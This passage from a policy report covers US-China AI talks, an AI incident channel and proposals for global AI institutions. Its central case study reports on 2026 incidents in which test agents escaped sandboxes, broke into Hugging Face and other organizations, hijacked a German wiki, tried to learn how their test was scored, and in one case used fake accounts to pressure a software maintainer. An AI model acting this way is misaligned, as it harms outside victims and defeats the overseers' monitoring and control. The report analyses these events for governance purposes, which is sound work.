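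Amodei (2026) set out a more detailed plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

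This is reasonable evidence that some developers think they face a dilemma like the one in the first table. Each could slow down alone, but they ask for a rule that would slow their competitors too. Critics offer other explanations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect itself from competition. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety that month accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also keep racing until others agreed to stop, so Anthropic's conduct is consistent with either explanation.

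The employees' letter is somewhat better evidence, because employees have less to gain from rules that keep out competitors, although many own shares in their companies. But even binding American legislation would leave Chinese developers free to continue. If the American lead were six months, two 90-day waits would use it up, unless Chinese companies waited too or the chip controls slowed them further.

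Some Chinese experts want restraint too. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by several of them. The AI researcher Yi Zeng has said there is no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, has described existing regional and bilateral AI agreements as fragmented and less effective than they should be. MIRI, an American research institute that favors an international halt to developing superintelligence, was looking for encouraging statements. The ones it found show that the subject is open to discussion in China, but not that the Chinese government would accept a limit.

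### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. Two years later, when Trump visited Beijing, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

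On 20 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented this as a channel for communication rather than anything like a treaty. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

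Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards each government published its own account. The American wording below comes from the White House text, as quoted and described in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

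| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

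The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," which Trump prefers to AI, but the Chinese ministry kept the ordinary name. The difference seems to be only in vocabulary. More importantly, both governments promised to exchange views and communicate, but neither promised to limit anything. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," while Xi said that its development should always remain under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

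*China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue as part of the existing trade consultations. They had already held a first session, and the next was due by the end of November. The two men have enough authority to make commitments, but the arrangement ties AI safety to a trade relationship that sometimes breaks down. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

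Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models as well as open a direct alert channel. Common testing methods could be useful even between rivals, as they are among safety institutes, because each country benefits from noticing when its own model is dangerous.

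Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote use took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI, as China Money Network reported, and of an action plan for the whole relationship.

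Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported that agreement. An unwritten promise may still influence the people who heard it, but later officials can easily deny or reinterpret it.

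The incident channel is also mostly unwritten. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would trigger it or what notice each side would give. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A working system would need answers to at least these questions:

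- Does a government have to report an incident inside one of its own companies if nobody abroad has been harmed yet?
- How soon must it send a warning, and what must the warning contain?
- Does the company have to tell its government in time?
- Who receives the message at night, and what can that person order others to do?
- May the recipient warn a third country or the company under attack?

### What earlier hotlines achieved

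The United States and China have set up direct lines before, and their record is mixed. In 1998 the two countries agreed on a line between their presidents. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Bill Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin, who did not speak to him for about a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone with authority.

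A telephone link between the two defense ministries followed in 2008. In the summer of 2022, China suspended several military contacts to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defense secretary's request for a call. The two countries' leaders did not agree to restore the suspended contacts until November 2023.

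Each of these lines probably worked technically, but Chinese leaders chose not to answer, perhaps because they had not yet settled on a position or wanted to show anger. This is a poor precedent for AI incidents, in which hours may matter and the government receiving the call may suspect an attack.

Direct contact has helped when both sides wanted it. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US strike. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that none was coming. An AI incident could create a similar misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a quick explanation, if believed, might keep Chinese officials from treating it as a military operation.

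The Soviet–American arrangements went further than any of these lines. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. From 1988, centers in both countries exchanged standardized notifications around the clock. The officials on duty did not have to judge whether a message was politically wise, because their governments had already decided which events required one. The US–China channel has no published equivalent of that duty, although the two militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

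Mistrust would remain a problem even with better rules. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, with agreed procedures for contact, but that rivalry and accusations of AI theft stood in the way. A government that sends a warning admits that one of its developers has failed, and may reveal what the developer's models can do. It has the strongest reason to warn the other side when that side is likely to find out anyway, so it is most likely to keep quiet about incidents that only the developer can see.

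In a crisis, the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, could use the channel to warn each other. But the channel covers only those two countries, and neither government has promised to pass warnings on to others. If an AI agent threatened computers in Brazil or India, American and Chinese officials could discuss the threat without telling the country at risk.

### Do the controls help or hinder the talks?

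Supporters of chip controls can argue that a lead makes restraint safer. Amodei, who has long favored strict controls, could say that his proposed waiting period is feasible only because Chinese developers have fewer chips. In the earlier example, a government that valued being left behind at −16 needed 95% confidence in its rival before it would hold back. If a larger lead reduced that loss to −6, the government would need 90% confidence. Even then, it would need a great deal of trust in its rival or a good way to check what its rival was doing.

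The controls also give the United States something to trade. China wants them relaxed, so American negotiators could offer chips in return for limits that both sides can verify. As long as only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, governments might be able to find out where the chips are, which would help them check a limit on large training runs.

But export controls also give China a reason to build a chip industry that the United States cannot influence. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators expected that further American curbs would push companies toward self-sufficiency. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is consistent with this, although China had sought chip independence well before 2022. If Huawei eventually supplies most Chinese developers, the United States will have less to offer in negotiations and will know less about China's computing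 capacity. A Chinese negotiator might also reasonably suspect that an American proposal to limit AI is another attempt to preserve an American lead.

So far the controls have not stopped the talks. Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen only days after Washington announced its latest restrictions. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that Trump was "Xi's best option," because Chinese officials blamed the new curbs on divisions within the American administration. On this view, pressure from the controls may even have encouraged China to keep talking. But the talks have required little of either side, so the fact that they have continued is weak evidence that a more demanding negotiation could withstand the same pressure.

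The effect of chip controls on US–China talks probably depends on what the talks are for. Prompt warnings can benefit both countries whoever is ahead, so the controls need not do much harm to a channel for reporting AI incidents if both governments keep it separate from their trade disputes. Limits on development, however, affect who wins the race. Chip controls could help with such limits only if the United States were willing to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint, or to use its lead to slow its own development. It has done neither, and it has kept chips off the agenda of the AI talks.

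Bessent could connect the AI dialogue with chip export controls, since he leads the dialogue and his department helped draft the November chip rule. In the trade cases, separate ministries of the same government sometimes wrote conflicting rules because nobody compared them. The separation between the AI dialogue and chip controls, by contrast, is deliberate, and the two governments could end it without founding a new institution.

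## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents as a test of crisis response

The United States and China agreed on the incident channel in September 2026, after the events that seem to have prompted it. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organizations' systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, as CNN and The Indian Express reported. In the largest case, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days. They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and were looking for ways to pass a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organizations after a setup error left their tests connected to the internet. Other OpenAI agents took over parts of a German wiki for programmers and used it as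 a message board. As far as is publicly known, none of these episodes caused lasting damage.

No single body was in charge of the response, so the break-ins are a fair test of what overlapping institutions do in an AI emergency. The dates vary considerably between cases.

| Step | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity begins | 11 July | April, in the earliest case | 24 May |
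| Victim notices | By 16 July | Two victims never did | 2 June |
| Developer identifies the cause | 20 July | 24 July | By August, possibly in June |
| Developer tells the victim | 20 July | 27 July, but one victim was out of reach | No notice reported |
| Public learns of it | 16 July (attack), 21 July (cause) | 30 July | 4 September |

### Detection and notice to victims

Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but the company did not know whose system it was.

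OpenAI had missed several chances to find out first. It acknowledged in its 26 August technical report that in late May one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The company took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July but resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. On 19 July another alert, about activity inside OpenAI's network, led staff to a set of Hugging Face credentials. Staff contacted Hugging Face the next day, and it recognized two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced.

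Each company had part of the evidence, and they put it together within about a day of OpenAI's alert. But this depended on a victim with unusually good defenses. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the two organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review 141,006 old test runs. It started the review on 23 July, identified all three cases the next day and sent notices on 27 July. By then one of the organizations had gone about three months without a warning.

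Neither developer had a clear legal duty to tell the victims. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report incidents to authorities, and Nolan (2026) found in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents to anyone.

### Victims outside the United States

The German wiki is the clearest foreign victim, and its operators seem to have had to handle the problem on their own. A moderator noticed the unwanted posts on 2 June and began deleting them, according to a timeline by the programmer Willison. The agents responded by making backup copies. Their activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

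The public learned of the takeover on 4 September, 103 days after it began, from Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The report drew on research by a small group that included the head of Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. The researchers had searched the web for traces of AI agents and found more than 15,000 edits. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The researchers suspect that some employees knew in June, because visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site shortly before the activity stopped. Neither Seetharaman and Satter nor Nolan mentions OpenAI notifying the people who run the wiki.

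Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers then found more places where agents had gathered, some within hours. This work was useful, but nobody had assigned it to them, and a less curious group might not have reported what happened on the wiki.

It is harder to tell whether other foreign organizations were warned. Anthropic did not name its three victims or their countries. OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack. It promised to notify the services' owners directly but did not name them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the European Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected any organizations in the EU. The Commission apparently still lacked a full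 answer more than two months after the first announcements.

### Notice to governments and other developers

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have informed the Commission privately before they went public. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned news article, reports that a Commission official said this on 31 July.

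The German case was less clear. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI, but would not say when. The AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), and the EU's code of practice adds deadlines such as five days for a cybersecurity breach. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that no deadline obviously applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm. OpenAI could also argue that the duty does not cover a model it never released, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

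California also has an incident-reporting law, SB 53. Analysts for the California State Assembly said an earlier version took a "light-touch approach." Large developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that none of the American transparency laws would have covered these events. After the Hugging Face attack, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

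Other developers got their warning from OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later and then urge other companies to do the same. But the announcement left out much of what developers needed to know. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were publicly asking for details by 24 July, and the full technical report came 36 days after the announcement. OpenAI had no duty to publish the report or to share anything with its competitors sooner.

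International organizations played little visible part in spreading the warning. The OECD, for example, logged the break-ins by Anthropic's models in its public incident monitor. But the OECD's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of what Anthropic had already disclosed, and the OECD does not present it as an official view. Such a record may help researchers count incidents later, but it could hardly have helped a victim in July.

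### Containment and the developers' pauses

Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems by closing the weaknesses, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials. It then tried to use commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out the irony of an American company using a Chinese model to defend itself against American ones. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. This access would have been more useful during the emergency, but nobody was responsible for arranging it in advance.

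OpenAI stopped the tests within hours of linking the 19 July alert to them. It reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, and it stopped training and using the model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. So even a developer with full control of its own computers needed ten days from the first alert to find everything it wanted to switch off.

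In August OpenAI briefly paused some training to add safety measures. From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review. The companies made these decisions themselves. The Commission could not have ordered a halt in July, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

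### Who investigated

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the attack. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged.

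OpenAI first said the agents attacked to get the test's solutions. METR's investigation concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not remove the agents' reason to interfere with the scoring.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of the company's own network, and its plans to prevent a recurrence. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to carry out the analysis.

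Critics thought these terms made real independence impossible. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. Its findings deserve a good deal of trust on the questions it was allowed to ask. Afterwards it called for deeper investigations into the causes of such incidents, and these investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

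California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate without an invitation. He announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. According to his complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27. If the two figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard of at most a third of them. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and no court has tested the claim yet, but it is the best available measure of how much voluntary disclosure left out.

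During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm and published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. Anthropic published a separate assessment. The incident shows that an official tester can cause the kind of event it exists to prevent. These explanations of what went wrong came from the institute responsible for the test and the company responsible for the model.

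### The lawsuit and the planned EU investigations

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on general California law against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

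The fines would probably not worry OpenAI much. At $2,500 per violation, even 10,000 proven violations would cost each of the two defendants $25 million. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices and a court to order it to change them. Such an order could be effective, but it would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

The Commission is moving more slowly. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission might open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc quoted a spokesperson as saying that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but the disputed exemption for research could defeat that argument. The EU's enforcement unit is also small, with 36 people when its powers began, according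 to The Next Web.

Criminal law offers little help because the main American law against hacking punishes people who gain access intentionally or knowingly, and it is difficult to show that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack. Even Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed there had been "no malicious intent," according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

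### Where the existing cybersecurity network fell short

Governments and companies already have a large network for responding to computer attacks. It grew out of the response to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and disabled thousands of machines. The United States funded a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that year, and in 1990 response teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). FIRST now has about 800 member teams in more than 100 countries. National teams receive reports, warn possible victims and help coordinate repairs. FIRST helps its members find and trust one another, and maintains common rules for labeling how widely recipients may share a warning, but it does not run the response to an attack.

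Parts of the 2026 response followed this network's practices. When OpenAI found that its agents had exploited flaws in another company's software, it privately told that company so the flaws could be repaired. One of Anthropic's models had posted a harmful package to a public software registry, which automatically removed it after about an hour. These steps worked because software companies had dealt with such problems many times.

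The network is less suited to an attack that begins inside an AI company. Its reporting duties usually fall on the victim, since ordinary attackers do not report themselves. Under EU cybersecurity law, for example, many important companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A 2022 American law takes a similar approach to critical infrastructure. But a victim cannot report an attack it has not noticed, and in Anthropic's cases the developer, not the victim, had the evidence. The developer also had the transcripts that explained the agents' behavior, and only it could stop the tests.

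Neither Hugging Face nor Anthropic mentioned a national response team in its first public account, but one may have taken part, since these teams often work confidentially. Response teams could probably have at least helped to notify victims, because they routinely find the right person to contact at a hacked organization. On 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach its third victim.

FIRST also has political limits. In 2019 it suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export restrictions. American controls meant to slow China can therefore weaken the technical contacts that both countries would want in an emergency.

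### Did having many bodies help?

On an optimistic reading, the bodies involved found out more together than any one of them would have alone. Hugging Face detected the attack, METR explained why the agents acted as they did, volunteers exposed the German wiki, and California obtained a count of incidents that OpenAI had not published. OpenAI's disclosure also led to one from Anthropic, and then perhaps to others from Meta and Google. A single regulator, particularly one with 36 enforcement staff, might have missed much of this.

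On a pessimistic reading, nobody clearly had to warn anyone outside government, and even the duty to tell governments was disputed. The public learned about the wiki only because outsiders happened to look for it. OpenAI argued that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such incidents, and promised to publish its own. That was a fair description, but a company that knows a website has been hijacked can tell the owner without an industry standard.

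Both readings are partly right, because they concern different tasks. An investigation is still useful months later, and several bodies with different powers can improve it, but a warning soon loses its value. Greece's lenders had weeks to act, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over in less than three days. The many bodies did well at investigating, but most became involved too late to protect anyone.

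The companies deserve some credit for goodwill. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic went back through its old tests though no law required it to. A company that expects a lawsuit may search less thoroughly or keep outside investigators away. The Commission tries to reduce this fear by not treating an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. But fear of punishment cannot explain all the silence, since OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks before California announced its investigation. With a duty to search and report, companies that look carefully would at least be treated no worse than those that do not.

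### What a US–China channel would have changed

If the incident channel had existed in July, it would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. The American government could not have explained the attack before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed this publicly the next day. At best, Chinese officials would have learned of it roughly a day sooner, and only if the company had told Washington immediately.

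The channel could have mattered more if the victim had been Chinese, because an explanation from Washington might have eased fears of a military operation. But if the dates had been the same, Washington could not have explained the attack until nine days after it began, when OpenAI found the cause. The channel could have helped more in Anthropic's cases, where six days passed between the discovery of the break-ins and the public announcement, long enough for a government to pass on a useful warning.

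None of this would have helped the German wiki, because the channel does not include Germany. The channel also would not have stopped a test, given investigators access to OpenAI's records or punished anyone. It could speed up the handoff from one government to another, but the longest delays in 2026 came earlier, inside the companies.

### How far the case can be generalized

These were relatively easy emergencies. The agents pursued narrow goals and ran on computers that their developers or close partners controlled, and nobody found that they had copied themselves elsewhere. METR found that activity in the Hugging Face attack declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's decisive alert. Stopping an agent that kept running on rented machines in several countries would require cooperation from people who had no obligation to OpenAI, and the events of 2026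 offer almost no evidence about whether they would cooperate.

Politics also made the response easier. The developers and the main victim were all American, and the victim was on good terms with OpenAI and shared its evidence within hours. If the victim had been a hospital in another country, it might not have known whom to call, and its government might have taken longer to believe that the attack was an accident.

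## Proposals to link the existing bodies or to found a new one

Some tasks in the 2026 break-ins were nobody's responsibility, and governments can respond in broadly two ways. They can link their existing institutions, so that a warning or a test result reaches a body that has to act on it, or they can found a new institution with duties and powers that the present ones lack. Scholars were debating this choice years before the break-ins, and heads of government have joined the debate since September 2026.

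### What a central institution would gain and lose

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of older institutions and weighed six considerations. They define centralization as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a subject. Trade is highly centralized in this sense, and environmental policy is not.

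| Consideration | Favors a central institution? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Yes | WTO rules influenced even environmental treaties |
| Efficiency and participation | Yes | Hundreds of environmental treaties, many with their own meetings and reports, strain small delegations |
| Slowness and brittleness | No | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
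| Breadth against depth | No | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends | Campaigners took landmines out of a slow UN forum and won a ban elsewhere |
| Coordination | Depends | Separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades |

The delays can be long. By their figures, 19 countries needed 8 months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, while 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on cuts of 38% in the talks that began in 1986. Talks about a new technology tend to be harder still when a few states have much more at stake than the others or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

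A central institution also makes many issues depend on one body. If a single AI agency failed publicly, governments might refuse to support a better one. An agency that survived without achieving anything could be worse, because it would hinder other efforts. Cihon and his co-authors therefore warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation." Shipping is a fair example, since the Kyoto Protocol left the industry's emissions to one agency, which has still not put a price on them.

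But fragmentation can become entrenched too. Cihon and colleagues accept that early decisions constrain later ones. A developer that has spent years under voluntary rules will probably resist binding ones. The WTO is also a hard model to copy. It had American support from the start, so its power may have come largely from the United States, and it lost its appeals body when the United States stopped approving appointments.

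A 2020 proposal was to leave the existing institutions as they were for the time being and monitor them. The monitoring would regularly check whether the institutions have conflicting rules, whether they are taking steps to complement one another, and whether they are organizing themselves to fill gaps. This could be done through surveys of experts, maps of the links between institutions, and automated comparison of their documents. Under the proposal, the OECD's AI observatory or the board of UN agency heads could review the results.

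This is sensible, but without a rule for when to stop monitoring and make a decision, one could monitor a gap indefinitely without filling it. A reasonable trigger for a decision would be a serious incident in which nobody had a clear duty to perform a necessary task. Such an incident occurred in the summer of 2026.

### The case for keeping many institutions

By 2024 many analysts had given up on a single solution. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assigns four functions to a future regime complex: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing AI's benefits, and promoting collective security. It argues that a complex suits AI because governments need progress on all four at once. A complex would also let them choose different members for different subjects and start with informal agreements where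 a treaty is not feasible.

The paper identifies two drawbacks. Without a coordinator, the institutions may duplicate work or leave gaps. Dissatisfied states may also choose whichever forum suits them or build rival ones, which is especially likely between the United States and China. To address these problems, the paper recommends shared principles and wide participation, as when Britain invited China to the 2023 Bletchley summit.

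Shared principles do little to fill gaps, however. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, give the example of fairness, which all G20 members accept as a principle for AI. At the time, the EU was moving to ban some facial recognition in the name of fairness, while China allowed systems that recognize people's ethnicity. A principle compatible with both policies can hardly determine who must warn whom about an escaped agent.

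Roberts and colleagues call the present arrangement a "weak regime complex" because its institutions have some links but mostly work separately. Fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with the organization to put its policy tools into practice. Roberts and colleagues would put strengthening the complex ahead of founding new institutions. They would align the existing institutions' targets, improve the exchange of information, form partnerships and create ways to resolve conflicts.

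Opponents of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) make several arguments. AI policy covers many loosely related problems, so an agency in charge of all of them would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. Large companies would have strong commercial reasons to capture it. AI also lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology, and there was no agreement that it threatened humanity's existence. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

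Some of these arguments have held up better than others. The strongest models do depend on a bottleneck, since only one company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. An agency concerned only with those models would not have to deal with facial recognition or bias in hiring. The IAEA's slow start can also support founding an agency now, because governments that want a capable one in ten years may need to begin with a weak one. The argument about capture has held up better, because the few outside investigators in 2026 depended heavily on the companies' cooperation.

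Roberts and colleagues also draw heavily on climate policy, where they think governments did better after they stopped relying on one central agreement. Expected warming has fallen, but annual emissions have not, so this evidence only partly supports their claim.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) give the most enthusiastic defense of many institutions in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They compare AI governance to the internet, which also has no central government. If one path fails, information takes another. Duplicate efforts serve as natural experiments because some succeed and others fail. By a well-known rule of thumb, a network's value grows with the square of the number of points it connects.

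The comparison is useful for tasks such as research, where one success is enough. But the rule of thumb counts possible connections. Ten institutions can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, and most of those pairs may never exchange anything. Internet routers pass traffic on automatically because they run shared protocols, but a safety institute that discovers a dangerous model has no equivalent protocol to follow. Self-organization also left the internet with weak security, as Kerry and colleagues acknowledge, and engineers had to add protections later.

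### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the international appeal *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. Its signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to look into founding an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when models reach certain levels of capability.

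Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. Four days later the total had reached 26 countries, but neither the United States nor China had signed, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Kazakhstan's president also signed. He had already taken his country into both the American-led minerals group and China's AI organization.

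The best argument for a new institution is that linking existing bodies would not give them powers that none of them has. No existing international body can verify what a developer is doing in a country that objects, for example. Guterres said that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" will not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If he is right, an effective pause would need someone to verify it.

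The two states with the most advanced developers have not signed, so an institution of willing states would verify very little. The leaders are also cautious in their wording. They want to "build on existing international mechanisms" and only explore founding an institution, which is compatible with much of what defenders of a regime complex recommend.

Still, the signatories could have some influence without Washington and Beijing, because they control access to their own markets. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that a company should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before it can sell in a market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency as a condition of its sale. Similar restrictions have worked elsewhere. Ports turned away ships that broke the oil pollution rules, and the Montreal Protocol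 banned trade in controlled chemicals with most countries that had not joined. Developers would also find a large group of buyers harder to abandon than Britain alone. But controlling market access would not give these countries influence over a model that a company or an army uses only internally.

### The Secretary-General's call

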